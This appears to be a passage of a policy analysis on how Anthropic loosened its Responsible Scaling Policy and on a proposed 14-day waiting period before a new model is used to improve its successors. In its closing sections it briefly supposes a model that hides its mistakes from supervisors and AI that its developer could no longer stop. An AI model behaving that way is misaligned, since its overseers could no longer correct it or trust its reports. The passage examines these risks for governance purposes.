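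Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its own progress towards them. The company considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

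Anthropic changed the tests, then the safeguards, and then what it would do if safeguards were missing. More exact wording in the thresholds would not have prevented these changes, because a company that can rewrite any part of its policy can always avoid an inconvenient result. One remedy would be to apply a relaxed requirement only to models whose training begins after the change. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

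### Whether the promises were too rigid

Karnofsky later defended the removal of the pause pledge, arguing that such rigid commitments had been a mistake. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the background to this view. It compares companies' commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a firm releases to find its faults. He argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should try out imperfect rules and revise them often. He thought critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open, rather than complain about a lack of rigour.

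In 2023 Anthropic promised safeguards for models several generations away without knowing what those safeguards would involve, and it later concluded that one company might be unable to provide them. A company in that position has to break its promise, stop work while its competitors continue, or redefine the safeguards until they are easy to meet. Anthropic openly withdrew the promise, which was more honest than redefining the safeguards.

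The critics reply that the lost trust outweighs the benefit of flexibility. The promise to pause mattered only if Anthropic would keep it when doing so required a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the capability levels that would have required one. Competitors and governments now have less reason to rely on its next promise. For example, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and worries that companies could do the same with any risk report the law required.

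The critics can also cite Anthropic's own review. In it, the company says the old policy made it treat safeguards as launch requirements, which led it to develop better classifiers for ASL-3. A nonbinding goal may not have the same effect when a launch is close.

Karnofsky's argument works best for the autonomy tests, which were openly provisional. It is weaker for the security standard and the pause. A company that is learning from experience should sometimes find that a promise was too lenient, but both of these changes loosened the requirements, and Anthropic made them when the requirements were about to become burdensome or when it could see that they would. The critics are probably right that this has made Anthropic's later commitments less believable, though nobody has measured how much trust the company lost or what a pause would have achieved.

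### Rules that start a clock

A company can avoid much of this argument with a rule that doesn't depend on judging whether a model is dangerous. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

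Anthropic adopted a shorter version, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, but may still use it for safety and security work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

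Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

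A waiting period would have avoided the argument over whether Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2, because the period starts when training ends, regardless of the rate of progress.

#### How much time a wait buys

Häggström, a mathematician, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and calculates that the rule would delay that point by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives about 12 to 18 months.

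Even these figures are upper limits, because they are based on research stopping during the wait, whereas Anthropic can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days delays research by only *W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model speeds up research by 20% | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
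| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The wait therefore slows progress most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when a delay is most valuable. But a 14-day wait slows progress very little. A better reason for the wait is that it gives people time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

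#### What a waiting period leaves undefined

Someone still has to decide which models the rule covers. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but that phrase is also vague and includes no number, so a series of small improvements might never trigger a wait. Anthropic's phrase, "advances the frontier", might cover every small improvement or only the largest ones.

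The end of training is also ambiguous, because developers keep training a model after the main run to improve its skills and shape its behaviour. If the 14 days started after the main run, most of them could pass before the model was ready for research. If they started after the last adjustment, staff might use an early version for research before the 14 days began.

The line between safety research and capability research will also be hard to draw. A tool that finds errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic draws this line itself. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge it, but the post finds no promise that anyone will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model.

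The same post says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see when it starts. Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off training a new model by more than a month, and the author accepts that a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. So the delay is probably real. But it ends when Anthropic is satisfied, and the company hasn't said what conditions must be met.

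These gaps are easier to close than the gap in "substantially increase", because establishing whether a model ran a certain job on a certain day doesn't require a theory of how novices make weapons. A company could list the covered models, publish the date each clock started, and let an evaluator inspect the computing records.

A harder problem is that the 14-day wait ends regardless of what testers find. If they discover on day 13 that a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, Anthropic can still use it for capability research on day 15. A complete rule would name the findings that extend the wait. Amodei's wider plan partly addresses this, because he also wants thresholds at which a model can't advance without evidence of specific safety properties. Somebody would still have to define those thresholds and properties and decide how much evidence is enough.

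Opponents who want to go further also need definitions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban makes the required action clear, but a regulator would need to recognise such a system before anyone finishes building it.
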